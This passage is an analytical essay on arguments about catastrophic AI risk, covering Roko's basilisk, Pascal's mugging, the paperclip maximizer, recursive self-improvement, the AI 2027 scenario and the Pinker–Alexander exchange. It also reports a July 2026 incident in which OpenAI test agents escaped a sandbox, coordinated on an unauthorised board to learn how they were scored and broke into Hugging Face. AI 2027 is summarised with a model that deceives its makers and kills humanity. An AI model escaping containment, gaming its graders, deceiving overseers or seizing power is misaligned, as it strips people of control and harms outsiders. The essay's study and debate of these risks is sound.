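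Critics of the rationalist community have used the story against it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* suggests that readers mentally replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The Matrix post includes links so that readers can see "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". Bensinger replied in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* that anyone with a few karma points (credit from other users' votes) could post on LessWrong, and that other users generally rejected Roko's post. He is right that one post is a poor guide to what a forum believes. The critics have a better case when they point to the reaction, because the forum's founder himself shouted at Roko and banned the subject.

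By 2026 the wider movement had become a target in national politics. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists for promoting AI "doom", a criticism that requires no knowledge of the basilisk.

### A former White House adviser's post

At least one senior official, Sriram Krishnan, apparently discussed Roko's basilisk inside the White House. He wrote in July 2026 that he had, according to a news aggregator's copy of a social-media post. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had been the White House's senior policy adviser for AI. He was an architect of the administration's "AI Action Plan", a blueprint for rolling back regulation and building data centres, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. In early June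 he had announced that he would leave at the end of the month, as Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported.

This is weak evidence. An aggregator's copy can omit the conversation around a remark, and people who mention the basilisk online are often joking. Even if Krishnan meant it literally, the post does not establish whether anyone in the discussion took the idea seriously, and there is no known effect on policy. Krishnan favoured rapid AI development, as a person who feared the basilisk would, but the White House described his work as part of a drive for American dominance in technology, and that aim explains his policies without the basilisk.

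No known survey covers policy practitioners' views of the basilisk. The claim that they dismiss it is an inference from its absence in policy documents and from what individual practitioners have said about other risks. That absence is ambiguous, because officials may have rejected the idea or never heard of it. Krishnan's post, if accurate, slightly strengthens the inference, because it means the idea reached people who write AI policy and did not visibly influence what they wrote.

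Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, has described a standard that would exclude the basilisk, although he was talking about AI regulation in general. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He would make exceptions for well-defined threats with specific technical remedies, for instance in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Ball is cautious about regulating early even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very probably arrive in under 20 years and calls AI-aided bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

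### What an official needs before acting

An official who wants to spend public money or restrict somebody's freedom has to justify it to ministers, courts and the people affected. The justification needs a causal path to the harm, some evidence that events could follow that path, a responsible party, a measure the official could take, and a way to tell whether the measure worked. No law sets out this list, and officials often act with one item missing, but the basilisk lacks all five.

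By contrast, the White House did act on the danger from AI models that are good at finding security flaws in software. In the spring of 2026 senior officials, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, grew worried about Anthropic's Mythos and other such models. The Spokesman-Review explains that they feared adversaries would use the models against government agencies, banks and critical infrastructure. In June Trump signed an executive order on the subject. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Advisor Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026) reports that the order lets companies volunteer their models for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

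| What an official needs | Roko's basilisk | Models that find software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A causal path | None from the AI to the donor, who has to predict its policy and cannot | An attacker uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, then breaks in |
| Evidence | An argument on a forum | Models have already found flaws |
| A responsible party | A machine that does not exist | The developer and the attacker |
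| An available measure | None that clearly lowers the risk | Testing before release, and early access for defenders |
| A sign of success | None | Defenders repair flaws before attackers use them |

The basilisk is weakest as a guide to policy. Suppose a minister takes it seriously. She could fund AI research to appease the machine, but a rival machine might punish everybody who helped. She could ban the research, but if the ban failed, she and everyone who voted for it would be targets for punishment. She has no way to know which error is worse. If no AI ever punishes anyone, she also won't know whether her policy prevented it or the threat was never real.

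A defender of Roko could name AI companies as the responsible parties and propose a rule against designs that carry out such threats, which is close to what Roko himself wanted. The rule would be sensible because machines should not torture people, but a legislator can see that without decision theory.

The fifth requirement is hard to meet for any extinction risk, because survival is weak evidence that a precaution was needed. Regulators cannot count the catastrophes they have averted, so they check intermediate steps, such as whether a model under test stays within its permissions.

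Meeting all five requirements does not guarantee forceful action. An earlier plan for the executive order gave the government 90 days' access instead of 30. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory and persuaded Trump to delay signing. The final order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Krishnan said a central regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*, which took the quote from the *Financial Times*.

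### Pascal's mugging

Someone who still fears the basilisk may answer that even a tiny chance of such a terrible harm should outweigh the lack of evidence. Yudkowsky named the problem with this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, three years before Roko's post.

Bostrom turned Pascal's mugging into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest, a promise of 2,000 times the money makes the exchange a good bet. Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise even less believable. But as long as Pascal gives the promise some probability above zero, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh his doubt. Pascal finally hands over the wallet for a promise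 of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

Suppose a government minister values each life saved at $10 million and funds any project whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. A visitor asks for $1 billion to stop a machine that he says will otherwise kill 10 billion people. The minister thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he is right and that his project would work. The expected benefit is therefore 10 lives saved, worth $100 million, so she turns him down.

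The visitor comes back and says, without new evidence, that the machine will also create and kill 10 trillion digital people. If the minister counts those lives equally and keeps the probability at one in a billion, the project now saves about 10,000 lives on average, worth $100 billion, so under her rule she should pay.

Next a rival warns her that 10 quadrillion people will die if she does fund the project. At the same odds, that is 10 million expected deaths, so she cancels it. The first visitor can then respond with a larger figure. Her policy now depends on who has named the greatest harm, and anyone can make up a larger one. A government that announced such a rule would attract people who invent threats to influence its decisions.

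Philosophers have proposed several ways out, each with a cost:

- The minister can let the probability fall as the claim grows. If every tenfold increase in victims makes the story a hundred times less believable, each exaggeration reduces the expected harm by a factor of ten. Robin Hanson suggested a reason for a penalty of this kind, which is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied the penalty strictly would have to reject a theory that gave them such influence, even with overwhelming evidence for it.
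- She can cap the harm that she counts. With a cap of 10 billion deaths the visitor's second story is worth no more than his first. But she then has no reason to prefer a disaster at the cap to one a thousand times worse.
- She can ignore every probability below some cutoff. A company could then divide a serious danger into small pieces. If it takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent.

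None of these is generally accepted as a solution. In practice, an official can do what most people do with a stranger's story and ask why anybody should believe it before asking how many people it involves. This is enough to dismiss the mugger's claim, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough when the possible harm is large and the story is not ridiculous.

### Pascal's wager and the comparison with religion

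The basilisk is usually compared to Pascal's wager. The Conversation calls the basilisk and its variations endless versions of the wager. According to both arguments, people should change how they live because they may be punished after death, and both rely on the size of the punishment to make up for the lack of evidence.

The God of Pascal's wager demands belief, which people can't produce just because it would be prudent, but the AI in Roko's basilisk demands money or work, which even an unbeliever can supply. The AI also spares people who gave the subject no thought, so anyone who persuades others of the basilisk puts them in danger, whereas a Christian missionary thinks he is saving his converts.

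*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the episode as "implicit religion", a term for religious patterns in a community whose members consider it secular. The pattern is striking on LessWrong, where people set out to perfect human rationality and regarded religion as its opposite. The resemblance to religion may help explain why the story gripped some readers, and it certainly explains why outsiders found it funny. It is also a reason for some caution, because people have long found stories of judgement and punishment compelling, with or without evidence. But it can't settle whether the reasoning is sound, which has to be checked directly.

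### When a small probability should count

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks many commentators set the bar for taking AI risk seriously far too high. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering".

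His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

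Price draws a stricter standard for AI from airline safety. Airlines operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

Aviation also has an official threshold. Under European and American certification guidance, a failure in an aircraft's systems that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. When regulators set this figure, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate among the 100 or so catastrophic failures they assumed were possible in a large aircraft. The European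 rule adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is.

Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for superintelligence, because there is no record of accidents and no agreed list of failures. Price's figure also lacks a unit when he applies it to AI instead of flights. If it applies to each release of a powerful model, and companies make 100 releases a year, the risk of human extinction over a century is about 1 in 1,000, which few people would accept.

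Price answers that the lack of firm statistics is a difference of degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and people who manage risk often have to work with experts' rough judgements. On Pascal's mugging, he grants that a low bar could forbid almost anything if somebody claims a large enough disaster, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

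This reply also works against the basilisk. Experts in decision theory are not warning governments about it, and Yudkowsky, whose theory Roko used, rejected the argument. A low bar also makes sense only if we know which action is dangerous. The engineers knew that launching was riskier than waiting, but a minister who fears the basilisk doesn't know whether to fund AI or ban it.

The less harm a false alarm would do, the more strongly the principle supports action on superintelligence. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse, whereas a criminal court would rather free some guilty people than convict the innocent. Studying a danger from AI, or testing models for it, is like admitting a patient for observation. A permanent worldwide ban would do far more harm if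 the alarm proved false, so it needs a stronger case. Price's argument is a very good one against refusing to look at the risk, which was his complaint about *Nature*, but it is much weaker as support for any particular law.

### The dispute over p(doom) figures

Price's answer to the mugging depends on figures such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction. Even if the true chance were a thousand times smaller than 10 percent, it would be 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times Price's limit. A critic therefore has to argue that such figures are almost no evidence of the true risk, not just that they are exaggerated.

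A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal comes close to arguing this. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real dangers from apocalyptic claims about climate change and nuclear power. They have learned to distrust seemingly precise figures for catastrophe and to examine the assumptions, the mathematics and how the catastrophe would actually happen. They say new risks usually look more like old ones than either the people raising alarms or their critics admit.

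They also think extinction is the wrong test, and their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. But it considered extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced extremely potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The essay asks why an AI able to take over that much industry unnoticed could not also make more warheads. RAND may have had reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the essay is right that a government should try to prevent a nuclear war whether or not anyone would survive it.

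The essay is less convincing on recent incidents. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It attributes the break-in to training that rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and the deliberate removal of safeguards. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, but these agents escaped the test and affected another company. The essay's explanation also shows how an AI system could cause harm without consciousness or malice, because a system that learns to cheat and hide it can do so again somewhere more important.

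P(doom) figures are of limited use in choosing a policy. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and another at 2 percent, and both think that better security around tests would cut it by a tenth. The first expects a reduction of 2 percentage points and the second 0.2. With eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction would save 16 million lives on average, so both advisers should support the measure if its drawbacks are modest. They may well disagree about a permanent ban, which gives up far more. In either case, showing that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth requires an account of how the disaster would happen and where the measure would interrupt it, which a p(doom) figure does not provide.

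Price and the Breakthrough writers are therefore less opposed than they seem. He explains why a possible catastrophe deserves attention before anyone can prove it is likely, and they explain what to examine next. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give an expert's unexplained number. The Breakthrough writers are more persuasive here, because an official cannot check a number without the reasons behind it.

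### From "the basilisk is absurd" to "superintelligence risk is absurd"

The Matrix post mocks the basilisk more carefully. It acknowledges that some people who fear superintelligence reject every form of the basilisk, but argues that the story still reveals the powers they attribute to such a machine. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of a scenario in which an AI can do whatever the plot requires, but it doesn't apply to arguments with weaker assumptions. Roko's threat works only if people can predict a future AI's policy in detail. An AI could harm people because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or a criminal could use an AI to attack a bank, without the victims predicting anything.

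The Trump administration changed its mind about AI safety in response to a more ordinary kind of argument than the basilisk. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model later made officials reconsider. They could worry about what that model could do to a bank's software while still finding the basilisk ridiculous.

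Ridicule has some force when a case depends on trust. If someone took the basilisk seriously, a listener may reasonably give less weight to that person's unexplained estimate of the chance of extinction. This doesn't justify doubting everyone who shares the conclusion. Price points out that Stuart Russell, a leading voice on the danger, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and is hardly a fringe figure. Ridicule matters even less when anyone can check the steps of an argument.

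People who warn about superintelligence make the opposite mistake if they answer every doubt by pointing out how many lives are at stake. They are then reasoning like Pascal's mugger, and officials are right to dismiss them. To be taken seriously, they need what Roko could not provide, starting with a believable account of how the systems companies are building now could lead to the loss of human control.

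## Scenarios that describe how AI could escape control

Three well-known scenarios try to explain how AI could escape control. In Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine takes over the world to achieve a trivial goal. In the intelligence explosion, AI improves AI until people can no longer keep up. *AI 2027* combines the two and adds dates. Unlike Roko's basilisk, none of them requires anyone to predict a future machine's thoughts, so experiments and incidents can provide evidence for or against each step. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal, and that AI speeds up AI research. There was much less evidence that AI's improvement can sustain itself, or that an AI could overpower everyone who tried to stop it.

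### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples involving paperclips. The first illustrates how alien a machine's motives could be. A superintelligence might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in a machine's goals, and it turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the story, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about curing cancer or winning wars.

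In the paper, Bostrom favoured building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" rather than banning it. He thought that somebody would probably build it sooner or later, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. In a post named after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the thesis a crucial part of their case. A common objection is that a mind able to understand ethics would see that paperclips aren't worth a single human life. Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to be better than people at moral reasoning. But a system could understand what people value without caring about it, as a good con man does.

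A better objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it describes what is possible, while policymakers need to know what is likely. Companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the resulting goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. But companies can reward only what they can measure. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI that learns to increase smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and rearranges people's faces. Researchers need experiments to find out how closely trained goals match intended ones, because the thesis cannot answer that question.

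Bostrom also argued that a machine would resist any change to its top goal that made the goal less likely to be achieved. He found this reassuring, because it implied that a friendly machine would stay friendly. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and pointed out that humans may not have one. Nobody writes an explicit top goal into today's language models either, so the argument applies to them only if training produces something similar.

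The next premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help achieve very different final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed it in 2008. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, could both use more computers. If engineers plan to switch off the first machine, it can make more paperclips by stopping them.

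The psychologist Steven Pinker has mocked the fear that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In the discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader quotes the line and objects that Pinker has misunderstood the argument. The reader is right, since the paperclip machine has no lust for power and resists shutdown only because it can't make paperclips when it is off.

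But the argument is much weaker for limited goals. A machine told to make 1,000 paperclips gains almost nothing from a second factory, and stealing one might get it switched off before it finished. Bostrom replied in his 2014 book that such a machine could never be completely sure it had made the right number, and might keep using resources to check. That follows only if the machine treats even the smallest reduction in doubt as worth any amount of resources. Designers could aim for a system that stops when the job is probably done, although they would still have to make sure training produced one.

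Finally, the machine needs enough power to act. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival, and could kill people, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. It might talk its keepers into letting it out even if it ran on an isolated computer with only a text screen. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

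The power premise is the weakest of the three, and its plausibility depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself. If this takes days, nobody else will have a comparable machine, but if it takes years, other companies and governments will have systems nearly as good and can use them to detect and resist the first one. Factories and laboratory experiments also take time, however quickly a machine thinks. An essay in Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, adds that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines. That would help, but a virus can spread before anyone has manufactured the vaccine.

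### How an intelligence explosion would work

Yudkowsky later used the name "recursive self-improvement" for Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement in the ability to improve. Getting better at training AI may therefore qualify, but getting better at chess doesn't. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

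Whether the loop explodes depends on how the growth rate changes as capability rises. If the growth rate of capability, C, is proportional to C raised to some power s, each doubling of C multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power s. The first doubling in the table takes 12 months.

| Change in the growth rate at each doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
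|---|---|---|
| Rises by the square root of two (s = ½) | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| Stays the same (s = 0) | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Falls by the square root of two (s = −½) | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 41 months. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the pattern would have to end before then, when chips, electricity or good ideas ran short. AI could still become dangerously capable before that happened. In the last row, AI improves AI at every step, as Good described, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

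Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much faster researchers find new improvements when existing algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If the answer is more than 1 percent, growth accelerates without extra people or computers. If it is exactly 1 percent, growth is steady, and if it is less, growth slows. The rows of the table correspond to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 percent. In established industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 percent because good ideas become harder to find. AI research has an additional feedback loop, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find better algorithms.

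To estimate the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
- The response of capability to more efficient algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.
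- The response of research effort to more capable AI is unknown.

The product must exceed 1, so the unknown quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and reaching the threshold would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gain.

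This is reasonable evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but different assumptions could easily reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. That figure lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the formula assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

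The laboratories' own measurements mostly show a rising contribution from AI. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that technical workers reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. None of these figures measures whether the next generation of models arrives sooner.

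The loop may also run into bottlenecks. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI agents propose ten times as many ideas and the company has the same number of chips to test them, most ideas will have to wait. Uneven progress has a similar effect. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI eliminates the computing one of them needs. Training then takes half as much computing, with no further gains until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also think acceleration is more likely in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer, than in messier work.

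An article in Persuasion argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because nearly every real process settles into a steady state. Self-improvement probably would level off eventually, but that gives no reason to expect the limit to be below superintelligence.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI will advance in the next few years. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that the pace of growth in effective computing, which counts both hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different event, because AI could take over all the research without tripling the pace of growth if each improvement were harder to make than the last.

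### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows what the first row of the table might look like from inside a company and a government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger. They extrapolated trends in computing and AI performance, ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would probably happen next. Its main steps are:

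- During 2026, AI coding assistants speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company.
- In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.
- In March 2027, OpenBrain has a model that programs better than the best human engineers, and runs huge numbers of copies of it.
- By September, its successor Agent-4 is better than people at AI research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them and pursuing goals of its own.
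- In October somebody leaks their warning to the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and American and Chinese AIs eventually combine into a system called Consensus-1. It makes people rich and healthy while it builds factories and robots. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers catch it deceiving them, and OpenBrain replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and the United States makes a deal with China, but a small group of people controls the most powerful technology in history.

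Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this to happen, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They therefore did not claim that it would probably happen by 2027.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the descriptive predictions were on track, but measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the middle of 2025, but the best model that summer scored about 75 percent. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65 percent of its original pace, superintelligence would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027.

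The forecasts then moved closer again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead gave a revised estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four to four and a half months. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's new date is still more than a year later than the scenario's date for the same step.

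They were sensible to change their forecasts when the evidence changed, and publishing their misses makes their work easier to trust than most predictions about AI. But the grades cover the least dramatic part of the story. Roughly correct predictions of test scores and company revenues in 2025 do little to confirm that an AI would deceive its makers in 2027 or kill them in 2030. Those steps rest on the same premises as the paperclip maximizer, although the AI has a more plausible goal and the story is far more detailed.

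### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed and to keep them apart. They got out, found ways to work together, and broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Jesse Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. By 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

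OpenAI and METR published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes them as looking for solutions and hints, which makes their behaviour sound like ordinary cheating. METR's finding is a little more worrying, because an agent that understands how people grade it can do better on every question, whether or not it does what they want.

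People who take the scenarios seriously see the incident as an example of instrumental convergence. While pursuing a narrow goal, the agents acquired access, information and allies that OpenAI had not given them. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face. Singal connects the incident to the old paperclip argument that a machine can be dangerous without malice.

The Breakthrough Journal essay takes the sceptical view that OpenAI's own training rewards and poor security led to the attack. OpenAI was also testing the agents on hacking, so they went too far with a kind of work they had been asked to do. Agents that broke into another company while doing somebody's accounts would be much stronger evidence of a general tendency.

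These explanations are compatible. Poor security explains how the agents got out, and the rewards may explain why they had learned to cheat, but the scenarios also predict that training for results will teach AI systems to use means their makers did not intend. If the behaviour ends once OpenAI improves the rewards and properly closes its tests, it was largely an engineering failure, but the sceptical reading will be hard to defend if agents keep doing similar things in ordinary work.

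The incident fell far short of a takeover. *AI 2027* describes a model in January 2027 that could break into servers, copy itself and evade detection. The July attack demonstrated only the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. An attempt to understand the scoring system is enough to explain what the agents did, without any drive to survive or gain power. The company running the test learned of the attack from the victim, which may be the most alarming part of the incident. The incident led to hearings and proposals for new laws.

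### Pinker, Alexander and the case for doubt

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker had doubted stories of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) refused, saying such debates are a spectator sport, but said he still considered most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer. Alexander soon replied with his own open letter, and Pinker responded at length in November.

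Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, according to the Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* (IT之家). He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. He wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

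Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines, until it becomes something like omniscience. He thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The Persuasion essay goes further and compares intelligence to beauty, a matter of subjective judgement. It adds that a machine may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

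Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that the same methods will produce further generations. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the differences between AI models' scores on many different tests. He also cites a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be bigger than people because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Although AI's abilities are uneven, he expects a system that keeps improving to eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst.

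Alexander makes the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. He reminds Pinker that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker pointed to simple problems that language models could not solve, and that later models solved them. A sceptic who says that progress will stop before AI reaches human ability now needs to explain why.

But Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds. We can infer little from a common factor in test scores about how quickly an AI could master things that no test measures, such as running a secret weapons programme, where it would have to wait for the results of real experiments. The forecast that coding and mathematics will accelerate before messier work fits Pinker's doubts fairly well. Even if GPT-9 surpasses people at every mental task, the conclusion that it would cause extinction requires further premises about its goals and power, which Alexander's evidence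 about intelligence does not establish.

Pinker had already attacked this chain of premises as "one dubious assumption after another" in remarks that the blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. His objection is a serious problem for any single story with many steps, including *AI 2027*. People who expect a catastrophe reply that there are many routes to it. Five independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance, would give a 23 percent chance that at least one happens. But the routes are not independent, because nearly all of them require an AI that has harmful aims and enough power to defeat the people resisting it. If either premise is false, most of the routes fail.

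An article in Persuasion argues that the story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", since AI could help against asteroids, famine and disease. Bostrom had made nearly the same argument in 2003, in the paper that introduced the paperclip maximizer. Both outcomes can be possible for the same machine, so the benefits are a reason not to stop AI research lightly, but they are not evidence that the machine will be safe.

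Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that people take from films, and compared it to an alien landing. Many people probably did get the idea from films, but that doesn't affect whether the risk is real. The comparison with aliens fails because companies are trying to build superintelligent AI.

### What has evidence and what is still conjecture

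The premises of the three stories differ greatly in how well anyone has tested them.

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend | Strong: the Hugging Face attack | How common this is in ordinary work with good security |
| Different goals lead an AI to seek the same means | Some: the agents sought access, information and help | That AI systems generally seek resources or resist shutdown |
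| AI speeds up AI research | Strong, though the size of the effect is disputed | That the effect is large enough to sustain itself |
| AI will far exceed people in nearly all cognitive work | Rapid progress across many tests | When it will happen, and whether messier work will keep pace |
| A superintelligence could overpower humanity | Almost none that is direct | Nearly every step |

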